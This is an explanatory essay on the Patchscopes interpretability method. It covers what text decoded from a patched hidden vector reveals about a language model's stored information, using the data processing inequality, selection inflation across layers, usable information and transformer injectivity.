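# What text decoded from a patched representation shows about what the original model stored

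## What is done when text is decoded from a patched representation?

Decoding text from a patched representation is a technique from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A researcher takes an internal vector that a language model computes while processing one text, copies it into a second run on a different text, and lets that run continue and generate text. The researcher then reads the generated text as a description of the vector. The reference version of the technique comes from *Patchscopes*, by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024). A similar method, SelfIE, appeared at about the same time.

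Decoding is appealing because it turns a list of several thousand numbers, which means nothing to a person, into a readable sentence. But the second run also uses a language model, with its own layers, learned facts and prompt, so the generated text may include information that was never in the vector.

### Tokens, layers and hidden representations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, a transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token position. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden representation, written $h_i^{\ell}$.

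Two components do the work inside a layer. Attention computes, for each position, a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately, with the same function everywhere. Each component adds its output to the vector that is already there. With the normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

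$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'^{\,\ell}),$$

where $h'^{\,\ell}$ is the sum of the first two terms.

Attention is therefore the only way information about one token can enter another token's vector. This happens gradually, layer by layer, and is called contextualisation. In the models discussed here, a position can receive information from earlier positions but not from later ones. In the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example, the vector at "Wales" can draw on the whole name, but the vector at "Diana" cannot contain anything about "Wales" at any layer.

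That is why researchers who want to know how a model represents a named person or place usually read the last token of the name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) supported this choice in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They found that a model builds up a representation at the last position of the subject's name that encodes many of the subject's attributes, and that this information comes mainly from the early MLP blocks. In Qwen-based models, however, early attention layers contribute more at that position than the MLP blocks do, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). The finding that attributes build up at the last position has held up, so within a few layers the vector at "Wales" may contain facts that come from the model's weights and appear nowhere in the prompt.

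### Probes, projections and patching

The older way to find out what a vector contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden representation $h$. A linear probe computes $g(Wh + b)$. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples and have to list the possible answers in advance. If the probe predicts well, it can decode the property, but as Barez and colleagues stress, this doesn't show that any later layer of the model uses the property.

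Another method, the logit lens, needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the matrix that the model applies after its last layer to score possible next tokens. This produces a ranking of single tokens, which is often hard to interpret when the vector comes from an early layer.

Patching means replacing a hidden representation in one run with a vector taken from another. Researchers have mostly used it to find out where in a model a piece of information does its work: they swap the vector and see whether the answer changes. A recent example is *Relation Before Entity* (2026), which compares prompts that ask for the same relation about different entities. Swapping the vector at the entity's own token made the answer follow the new entity in 90 to 100 per cent of cases in early and middle layers. (At the very bottom of the stack this is close to swapping the word itself, so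 the high early figures should not surprise anyone.)

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the same operation for a different purpose. In a Patchscope, they insert the vector into a prompt written to elicit a description of it, and the continuation is the result.

### The four steps

In a Patchscope, four items, $(S, i, M, \ell)$, identify the representation under study, and five more, $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$, specify how it is decoded in a second run. The right-hand column gives the values for the example in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' main text.

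| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the Diana example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | source prompt | "Diana, Princess of Wales" |
| $i$ | position in the source prompt | the last token, "Wales" |
| $M$ | inspected model | Vicuna 13B |
| $\ell$ | layer that supplies the vector | 1 to 6, one at a time |
| $T$ | target prompt | three names with descriptions, then "x" |
| $i^*$ | position in the target prompt | the last token, "x" |
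| $f$ | mapping applied to the vector | none (the identity function) |
| $M^*$ | reading model | Vicuna 13B again |
| $\ell^*$ | layer that receives the vector | the same number as $\ell$ |

Vicuna 13B is a 2023 chat model with 40 layers. Its makers fine-tuned it from Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared.

The researcher first runs the inspected model normally on the source prompt and keeps only one vector, $h_i^{\ell}$. If needed, a function $f$ then converts the vector into a form that suits the reading model. A model reading its own vectors at the same layer needs no conversion. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Vicuna 13B to predict next tokens from vectors of the smaller Vicuna 7B, they first fitted an affine mapping (a matrix plus a constant vector) between the layers of the two models.

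In the third step the reading model processes the target prompt up to layer $\ell^*$, which produces a vector $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ at the placeholder. The fourth step overwrites that vector,

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

and the run goes on from there. The layers above $\ell^*$ process the inserted vector, the reading model emits a token, that token returns as input, and so on until a phrase or a sentence is complete. Everything from the overwriting onward is the post-patching computation.

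The target prompt determines what kind of text is decoded. For Diana, it starts with "Syria: Country in the Middle East", then describes Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor and Samsung as a South Korean electronics company, and ends with a bare "x". A model that continues the pattern will describe whatever replaces "x". Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024), in a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*, use a prompt of repeated words ("cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?") so that the reading model will repeat the inserted item as a word. When they inserted the vector for the pronoun "It", taken at layer 4 from a text about Patchscopes, the model output "Patchscopes". A third kind of prompt is used to get an attribute. For example, "The largest city in x" should yield New York City when the vector for "States" from "United States" replaces "x".

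The amount of computation after the patch is therefore a setting, and it varies widely. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the logit lens is a Patchscope in which $\ell^*$ is the last layer and only the conversion into token scores remains. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) observes that the word-repetition version involves more of the model's computation. In the Diana example at layer 6, the inserted vector passes through 34 more layers before the model produces the first token, and each later token takes a full pass through all the layers. An ordinary pretrained model does all this without training for the task, though some later methods train the reading model for it.

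### Diana, layer by layer

With the vector from layer 1 or 2, the reading model continued the "x" with "Country in the United Kingdom", and with the vector from layer 3 it wrote "Country in Europe". At layer 4, the output described a title that queens hold in their own right or by marriage. At layer 5, the output described the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. The output first named Diana at layer 6, where it also gave her dates, 1961 to 1997, called her the first wife of Prince Charles, and mentioned her beauty and humanitarian work.

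Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret the sequence as the model gradually resolving which person or thing the name refers to. The first outputs fit "Wales" alone, the next ones fit "Princess of Wales" without specifying which princess, and the last fits the whole phrase. On this account, the vector at "Wales" takes in the preceding words from right to left over successive layers. Hussein and colleagues report the same backward order in other names. Ghandeharioun and colleagues added the labels in this interpretation to the generated text by hand.

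Some other names follow the same pattern as Diana. With "Will Smith" as the source prompt, Vicuna 13B's outputs first described the Smithsonian museum, then the actor at layer 3. With "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B's outputs described Great Britain, then the Wall Street crash of 1929, then Alexander at layer 5. To measure this across many names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the descriptions generated for 200 very popular and 200 very obscure entities with Wikipedia's, using a score for overlapping word sequences. Similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and obscure entities scored much lower throughout.

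The decline after layer 5 could come from the patch itself, so it doesn't show that the vectors lose track of the entity. The patch replaces the placeholder's vector at one layer and leaves the "x" in place at the layers below, where tokens generated later can still pick it up. For "Paris Hilton", the outputs were correct at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 the reading model described a placeholder for a variable. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning that uses Patchscopes as its main tool, warns that text from shallow layers is also noisy and can match the entity of interest by accident. It therefore filters the outputs by sentence similarity and reports the results with and without the filter.

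### Two runs, one set of weights

The source prompt in the Diana example contains only a name, so the years of her birth and death, her marriage and her humanitarian work must have come from the weights of Vicuna 13B. But those weights acted on the vector both in the first six layers of the run on the source prompt and in all the computation after the patch in the second run. The output alone does not show which stage supplied the facts.

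The problem arises even in the first row, where the vector comes from layer 1 and has gone through one round of attention and one MLP block. The vector could already contain the fact that Wales is a country in the United Kingdom, but it seems more likely that the second run supplied it, as it would have if the prompt had contained "Wales" in place of the "x".

Ghandeharioun and colleagues state the limitation when they introduce the method. The computation after the patch can add information to the representation, so there is no guarantee that the representation stored everything in the text. They argue that the procedure does guarantee that nothing further from the source prompt gets in, because the vector has been taken out of that prompt and contextualisation has stopped. They therefore claim only that a Patchscope reveals whether information "can be decoded from the patched representation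 via the post-patching computation". In an appendix on attribute extraction, they add that success means the vector holds enough for the model to compute the attribute without the original context, though the vector need not encode the attribute explicitly.

For Diana, the guarantee means that the second run had no access to the words "Diana", "Princess" or "of", so whatever it wrote about her had to come from the one vector and what the model had already learned. This is some evidence of what the vector held, but weaker than one might hope, because the title alone nearly identifies her. A language model given a vector that held "Princess of Wales" and no trace of the first name might still write about Diana, the most famous woman to hold the title.

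The layer-5 output seems to count against this suspicion, since the reading model had the title there and did not generate her name. But the comparison is confounded. In this set-up $\ell^*$ always equals $\ell$, so both the vector and the layer where it enters the second run change between the fifth and sixth rows. Hussein and colleagues avoid this confound in their version of the Diana study by patching every vector into the first layer. This adds post-patching computation, because a vector that has already been through several layers then passes through almost the entire stack again. They find that resolution typically happens in the first half of their model's 40 layers, which agrees with the earlier result but does not show what the second run contributed.

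Other methods make it plausible that the inspected model could distinguish Diana from other entities by about this depth. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell entities apart and got F1 scores of around 0.9 (the maximum is 1). The best layers were about a fifth of the way up the model (layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2 7B). They also ran a Patchscope on Llama-2 13B in which the reading model only had to choose which of two entities the inserted vector referred to. Its best accuracy was about 74 per cent, with vectors from layer 4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, their vectors had an advantage over Diana's because they fed each sentence to the model twice and read the second mention, so the representation could draw on the full sentence around the name.

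A bare name provides less information for its last token's vector to encode, and Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) show how much this can matter. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, they tried to regenerate names from the vector of the last token, using one trained vector to prompt the model. The best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of the names exactly, or up to 93 per cent when they could also see the original sentence and copy from it. They conclude that the last token generally does not store the whole name, although the middle-layer vector is enough to regenerate frequent names. Diana is a very frequent name, so her case is favourable and a poor guide to obscure entities.

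None of these experiments examined the vector in the sixth row of the Diana example. It may have contained a full reference to one particular woman, including her dates and marriage, or just a title and weak information about a first name, from which 34 more layers and a few generated words produced the rest. The experiments therefore don't show whether Vicuna 13B had already resolved the name to Diana at layer 6 or whether the second run completed that step.

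## What does removing the source prompt guarantee?

Removing the source prompt guarantees that the generated text can convey no more information about that prompt than the vector does. This information-theoretic inequality is easy to prove, but it covers less than it first seems to and does not apply to several common experimental set-ups.

Write $h$ for the vector taken from the source prompt $S$, and $Y$ for the generated text. The researcher holds the target prompt, the reading model and the layers fixed. The text then depends only on $h$, and perhaps on some random draws if the reading model samples its tokens. Those draws have nothing to do with $S$. For someone who already has $h$, then, learning $S$ as well would be no help in predicting $Y$. Three quantities related in this way form a Markov chain, written

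$$S \rightarrow h \rightarrow Y.$$

If the reading model always emits its top-scoring token, $Y$ is a function of $h$, a special case that Xie lists alongside the general definition in *Lecture 4*. The chain still holds if a conversion $f$ is applied between two models or if the reading model was trained earlier, as long as nobody adjusts $f$ or the reading model for the particular source prompt.

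### The data processing inequality

The entropy $H(S)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about which source prompt the researcher used. For $n$ equally likely prompts it is $\log_2 n$. The mutual information between prompt and text,

$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y),$$

is the average amount by which reading the text reduces that uncertainty. It is zero when the text is statistically independent of the prompt.

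The data processing inequality states that along a Markov chain $I(S;Y) \le I(S;h)$. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* has a short proof, which splits the information that $h$ and $Y$ jointly provide about $S$ in two different ways:

$$I(S;h,Y) = I(S;h) + I(S;Y \mid h) = I(S;Y) + I(S;h \mid Y).$$

The term $I(S;Y \mid h)$ measures what the text adds about the prompt for someone who already has the vector, and it is zero in a Markov chain. The term $I(S;h \mid Y)$ cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. No choice of target prompt or amount of post-patching computation can violate it, because the proof assumes nothing about how the reading model works.

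### Eight prompts and one bit

Suppose the source prompt $S$ is one of eight equally likely names: Paris, Oslo, Lima, Cairo, Mozart, Darwin, Cleopatra or Gandhi. The entropy of $S$ is 3 bits. If the vector takes only two values, one for the four cities and another for the four people, it retains one bit about the prompt.

A reading model that always emits its top-scoring token can produce only two texts from these vectors, one for cities and one for people. Suppose the city vector yields a forty-word description of Paris that mentions the Seine, the Louvre and the number of inhabitants. A reader learns that the source prompt was a city, which reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, but Paris is still no likelier than Oslo. The same forty words would appear if the prompt had been "Lima", so the mention of the Louvre must have come from somewhere other than the source prompt. Across all eight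 prompts, the text can name the right city or person at most twice, and no other target prompt could raise that 25 per cent limit.

Sampling makes the outputs more varied but doesn't change the bound. The city vector might yield hundreds of different descriptions, some of Paris and some of Cairo, but each description would be equally likely for all four cities.

The example depends on having eight prompts. Mutual information is defined over a set of possible source prompts and their probabilities, so with a single prompt both sides of the inequality are zero. We can't work out how many bits the Diana output conveys about "Diana, Princess of Wales" from that output alone. We would need to patch in other names the same way and see which words of the description change.

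### How much a real vector retains

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, trained for any finite number of steps, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical in any model or at any layer they tested. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports the same for LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

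In the eight-name example, a real vector almost certainly retains all 3 bits, so the inequality reduces to $I(S;Y) \le 3$, which would be true of any text. The numerical bound is therefore close to useless for actual language models.

Even if a vector holds all 3 bits in principle, the reading model may not be able to use them all. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found after the first layer were 0.001 apart. That is far above their collision threshold of one millionth, but a difference that small might not change a single word of the output.

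The inequality does help when the vector retains nothing about which source prompt it came from. Since later words cannot affect an earlier position, the vector at "Paris" is identical in "Paris Hilton" and "Paris in the spring". For those two source prompts, $I(S;h)$ is zero at every layer. If a reading model given that vector wrote about a hotel heiress, the researcher could be sure without further tests that the heiress came from the reading model's own associations.

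### What the bound leaves out

"Information" in the inequality means variation across source prompts. The reading model's weights are the same for every prompt, so facts stored in them don't add to it. The inequality therefore bounds what the text conveys about the source prompt, but not what it conveys about the world. For example, one bit is enough to switch between two long biographies, each full of correct dates and places.

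The original guarantee, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues word it, covers information about the source prompt, but informal versions tend to omit this qualification. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Faithful-Patchscopes* that because patching halts contextualisation, any information in the generated text must be recoverable from the source representation through the later computation. This holds for information about the source prompt, but read literally it is too strong. In their own leading example, they take the vector for "broccoli" from a text that describes the broccoli as purple, and the reading model answers that it is green, drawing on what it has learned about broccoli in general.

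The second omission is that the chain treats everything from the source prompt to the vector as a single step. By the time the vector is extracted, $\ell$ layers of attention have already added context from other tokens. A fact decoded from the vector at one token may therefore have entered the model at another token, several words earlier.

In the attribute-extraction experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, some correct answers may have come from the source prompt. For names such as "United States", they took their source prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut them to windows of at most 20 tokens around the name. Suppose a window mentions dollars before it mentions the United States. Attention could then carry "dollar" into the vector at "States" before extraction, and a correct answer about the currency would reflect the passage, regardless of what the model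 knew about the country. The filtering they describe does not exclude such windows. Using only the name as the source prompt avoids this problem, although the earlier words of the name can still affect the vector.

### Set-ups that break the chain

The proof needs every influence of $S$ on $Y$ to run through $h$. If the target prompt $T$ also varies with the source prompt, there is a second route, and the most that follows is

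$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;h,T).$$

When $T$ contains the whole source prompt, the right-hand side is $H(S)$ even if the vector is pure noise.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) use a set-up of this kind in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They save a model's vectors as it solves arithmetic word problems step by step, then patch them one at a time into a second run, where the model gets the same question but is told to give only the final answer. Llama 3.1 8B solves 84.6 per cent of the problems step by step and 8.7 per cent when it answers directly. Many single patches turn a wrong direct answer into a right one, and Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode enough information to solve the task.

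But the reading model receives the question, so a vector that conveyed no more than "work this out in steps" could rescue a good share of the problems. Some of the results fit that explanation fairly well. Patches from verbs succeed 41.8 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for patches from the numbers that go into the arithmetic, and patches from the first quarter of the solution do better than patches from the last, when most of the intermediate results are available. In a control that replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, the answer stayed correct in 20.7 per cent of cases, so the content of the vector matters for most of the successes. But the control can't distinguish a partial solution from a cue to start reasoning, because a random vector contains neither.

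Ghandeharioun and colleagues come close to the same problem in an experiment on two-step questions, such as who is the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. Although they describe the source and target prompts as the same query, the source prompt they actually use is "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and the target prompt is "The current CEO of". Neither prompt can attend to the other, so the chain is intact.

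A subtler leak occurs when the target prompt names the candidate answers. For the purple broccoli, Gong and colleagues use the prompt "The color of x is green or purple?" A reading model that ignored the vector and picked one of the two colours at random would be right half the time, more often than if it had to come up with a colour unaided. They ask every question twice, with the colours in both orders, and average the results, which cancels out the effect of any preference for the first option but leaves the answer in the prompt.

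How much harm this does depends on the comparison. If the researcher patches vectors from "purple broccoli" and "green broccoli" into one and the same target prompt, the chain holds, and a difference between the outputs has to come from the vectors. If the candidate colours change with the item, the target prompt itself gives something away about the source. (Gong and colleagues also repeat the placeholder "x" to match the number of tokens in the noun, which gives away the noun's length. It is hard to see that mattering much for colours.)

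The chain still holds when many positions are patched at once, but it is nearly useless because the bound becomes $I(S;h_1,\dots,h_n)$. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), for example, trains the reading model to answer questions about another model's vectors. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes LIT as inserting the vectors of all token positions from one layer. Together, those vectors encode the whole source prompt.

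Nikolaou and colleagues demonstrate an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its vectors. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, processed by GPT-2 Small. The algorithm needs the vectors from all positions, and the paper leaves efficient recovery from a single vector to future work. Li and colleagues, who trained models to reconstruct the input, also got much better reconstructions from all positions than from one. Patching a single vector therefore does keep some information about the prompt from the reading model in practice, even if the vector identifies the prompt in principle.

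The last kind of leak can occur when a researcher chooses which text to report. Suppose a researcher patches one vector into 32 layers, gets 32 texts, and reports the one that contains the right answer. The researcher chose that text using the right answer, which depends on the source prompt. The reported text can therefore convey information about $S$ that never passed through $h$, even though each of the 32 runs satisfied the inequality.

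### One success in 32 attempts

Scoring rules often include this choice. In the attribute-extraction experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues count an example as correct if the answer appears within 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. The probe they compare with the Patchscope makes one prediction per source layer.

Let the reading model guess, with probability $p$ of being right at any one target layer. If the guesses at 32 layers are independent, the probability that at least one is right is

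$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

For $p = 0.05$, this gives a score of 0.81, which a method could reach by choosing blindly among 20 options each time.

Real guesses are not independent, since a vector inserted at layer 9 will usually produce much the same text as at layer 10. A crude correction is to divide the layers into blocks and assume that all layers within a block give the same output. With 32 layers, blocks of four give 8 independent attempts, and blocks of eight give 4.

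| Chance of a right guess at one layer | 32 independent layers | 8 blocks of 4 layers | 4 blocks of 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 15% | 8% |
| 5% | 81% | 34% | 19% |
| 10% | 97% | 57% | 34% |

Correlation between the outputs reduces the inflation a good deal, but eliminates it only if all 32 succeed or fail together. If they amount to just four independent attempts, a guesser with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt still scores 19 per cent.

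The any-layer rule distorts a published score more when the answer is easy to guess. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment, the Patchscope scored 91.9 per cent on naming the phase of a substance, against the probe's 73.8. If the reading model guessed evenly among solid, liquid and gas, four effective attempts would give it 80 per cent and eight would give 96, so that comparison is worth very little. On naming a company's CEO, the Patchscope scored 47.8 per cent and the probe 5.0. A CEO's name is very hard to guess, even in 32 attempts, so the any-layer rule can explain only a small part of that result. Ghandeharioun and colleagues correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons across the 12 tasks, but not for the choice among target layers.

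Li and colleagues found what looks like the same inflation in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the inspected model on biographies of invented people whose attributes they had shuffled at random, so that nobody could infer an attribute from a name. Under the any-layer rule, a Patchscope named the right favourite sport in 24 per cent of cases and the right board game in 27 per cent. LIT, which gives one output per question, scored 8 and 1 per cent. The Patchscope scored 0 per cent on favourite foods and 1 per cent on favourite drinks. Li and colleagues attribute the two high scores to chance, because there are few common sports and board games to choose from. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a hit rate of less than 1 per cent per layer is enough to produce a score of 24 per cent if the layers are independent, and a rate of about 7 per cent is enough with four effective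 attempts.

They also report results for one fixed pair of layers, taking the vector from layer 15 and inserting it at the bottom of the reading model. On real-world facts, accuracy fell from 31 to 11 per cent for a country's currency and from 73 to 16 per cent for an athlete's sport. Not all of that drop is inflation, because the higher figures average over source layers 1 to 15 and the fixed pair may be a poor one. The success rates that Ghandeharioun and colleagues plot for individual pairs vary widely.

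The number of attempts can be much larger than 32. In their experiment on two-step questions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues count a question as correct if any combination of source and target layer produces the right answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so there are 1,600 combinations. By this rule, the Patchscope answered 50 per cent of 46 questions correctly, compared with 19.6 per cent for the unmodified model, which had one attempt at each. The researchers present the result as a proof of concept and acknowledge that they used prior knowledge of how the questions were built.

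Mehrafarin and colleagues search over every token of the written solution as well as half the layers. With this search, 99.5 per cent of the problems count as recoverable in Llama 3.1 8B. Individual patches succeed between 18 and 33 per cent of the time, averaged by layer. At a 20 per cent success rate, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98.8 per cent of the time. Their random vectors would probably also score high given as many attempts. The per-patch rates they also report are much more informative.

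Testing whether any layer works is reasonable if the question is whether the answer can be produced from the vector at all. The chance level must then be measured by the same rule, with uninformative vectors and the same number of attempts. For other questions, researchers need to fix the layers before looking at the answers, or choose them on separate examples. Gong and colleagues choose one patching layer for each model, using a score that depends on the known answers. This is a much milder form of selection than choosing a new layer for every example, because the same layer has to be used for the whole data set.

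## What can it mean that a representation stores something?

A claim such as "this vector stores the capital of France" can mean three things. The vector may identify the capital, meaning that someone who knew exactly how the model turns text into vectors, and had unlimited time, could work out the city from the vector alone. The capital may be easy to read, in the sense that a particular reader with limited abilities can extract it. Or the inspected model's later layers may use the vector as a record of the capital. A vector can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so a reading model's output of "Paris" does not by itself establish all three.

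### Four countries and two bits

Suppose the source prompt names France, Japan, Egypt or Peru with equal probability, and the vector at the country's last token encodes only which country was named. We can think of this vector as a number from 1 to 4. The model has not yet looked up any facts about the country.

The four capitals are equally likely, so the entropy of the capital is 2 bits. The vector determines the capital, so the mutual information between them is the full 2 bits, even before anything has looked up the capital. The vector also determines the currency and the dialling code.

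How much a reader learns from the vector depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose every reader understands the number code and knows which four cities are possible. A reader without a table of capitals must give each city a probability of one quarter whatever the vector is, and so learns nothing. A reader who knows only the capital of France is certain of the city when the vector stands for France. For each of the other three countries, three cities remain possible, which leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. This reader's average uncertainty is $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1.58 = 1.19$ bits, so the reader has gained $2 - 1.19 = 0.81$ bits.

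| Capitals the reader knows | Bits of uncertainty left | Bits gained from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| France | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| France and Japan | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| all four | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The vector is the same in every row, so all the differences come from the readers. A language model that outputs "Paris" when this vector replaces its placeholder belongs in the bottom row.

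The inspected model's later layers determine whether it uses the vector as a record of the capital. If the prompt then asks for the continent, perhaps no layer retrieves a capital. If it asks for the capital, later layers use the vector to represent the country and retrieve the capital themselves. Replacing France's vector with Japan's would then change the answer from Paris to Tokyo even though the vectors store only countries, so the change would wrongly look like evidence that they store capitals.

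### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general definition of what a limited reader can gain. They describe the reader by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, the predictive family. Each function $f$ takes some side information $x$, or none (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible answer $y$. The reader's uncertainty is the smallest average log-loss that any function in the family achieves:

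$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing. The usable information is the difference,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \rightarrow Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

For the reader without a table of capitals, both terms are 2 bits, so the difference is zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the definition gives the amount of variance that a linear regression explains. A linear probe's score on a numerical property therefore measures usable information.

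Xu and colleagues require that the reader be able to ignore the input, which keeps usable information from falling below zero. A Patchscope with a fixed target prompt is a single function and can't ignore the patched vector, so applying the definition requires adding constant guesses to the family. Usable information is then how much lower the reading model's log-loss is than that of the best constant guess, or zero if it isn't lower. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding figure for a single example can be negative. This would happen if the reading model correctly recognised Australia but confidently gave its capital as Sydney.

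Letting the researcher choose among many target prompts enlarges the family, so the usable information stays the same or rises, but estimates of it become less reliable. For predictions with bounded log-probabilities, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the true value and an estimate from $N$ examples. The bound is larger for families that fit random data better, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

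The main difference from Shannon information is that computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. Given the public key and unlimited computing time, anyone could turn a message into its RSA-encrypted version or back again, so both versions have the same mutual information with anything we might want to predict. But an ordinary reader of English gets almost nothing from the encrypted one. If $t$ stands for decryption and $\mathcal{V}$ for methods of processing natural language, then

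$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \rightarrow Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \rightarrow Y) \approx 0.$$

The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, but it fails for usable information because $t$ performs a computation that no function in $\mathcal{V}$ can perform.

The same thing happens in the four-country example if the next layer looks up the capital and writes the city's name into the vector. The vector's mutual information with the capital is 2 bits both before and after the lookup. For a reader who can recognise city names but has no table of capitals, the usable information rises from 0 to 2 bits. Any account of a model "retrieving" a fact over successive layers has to be about usable information, because the Shannon information was there as soon as the model read the country's name.

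*Conditional probing* (2021) suggests a way to detect such a lookup. It compares a probe that receives baseline information $B$, with zeros in place of the vector, against one that receives both $B$ and the vector. The improvement estimates how much usable information the vector adds to the baseline. For capitals, $B$ could be the country's name, and both probes could be tested on countries absent from their training data. A vector that only repeats the country's identity would bring no improvement, while a vector that contains the city's name would. But this works only if the probe can't map countries to capitals itself. A large language model is a good reader of representations, but it could answer from the country's name alone, so the vector would add nothing in either case and the comparison wouldn't show whether the inspected model had already done the lookup.

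### Every vector identifies its prompt

In a real transformer, identifying a fact is a very weak requirement, because different prompts almost surely get different last-token vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this under mild conditions. The vocabulary and maximum prompt length must be finite, each block must have at least one attention head, and the initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition.

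The proof considers the squared distance between the vectors of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic too, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. Training doesn't produce collisions either, because a gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set with no volume, apart from negligible exceptions. There are finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

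Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for accidental collisions in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B by taking the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together and appending every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

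If the vector determines the prompt up to its own position, it has as much information as that text about any property $F$ that the text determines. The last vector of "What is 4,817 times 3,964?" therefore identifies the product, whether or not the model can multiply. The theorem also covers models at initialisation, so even in a transformer with random weights, the vector identifies the capital of France whenever the prompt names the country. If "stores" means only this, a model trained on geography and an untrained one store exactly the same facts.

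### Finite precision and the cost of search

The theorem is about vectors of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden representation consists of 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so for prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must share one. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the theorem can't be literally true of long prompts. This doesn't make collisions likely in practice, because the number of possible vectors is still enormous.

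Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and again found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two vectors rose from 1.27 to 2.28 with 4-bit weights. They take this as a sign that the vectors remain well separated, but the distance alone is hard to interpret because rounding may also change the length of the vectors.

The size of the search is a bigger obstacle. With the vectors from all positions, the token-by-token inversion algorithm SIPIT needs at most about 2.6 million trials for a 20-token prompt in a vocabulary of 128,000. With only the last vector, there is no way to confirm the first token before guessing the second, so a blind search would have to cover around $10^{102}$ prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, and with all the vectors it took 28 seconds on average to recover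 a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order. It also tolerates some noise in the vectors, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

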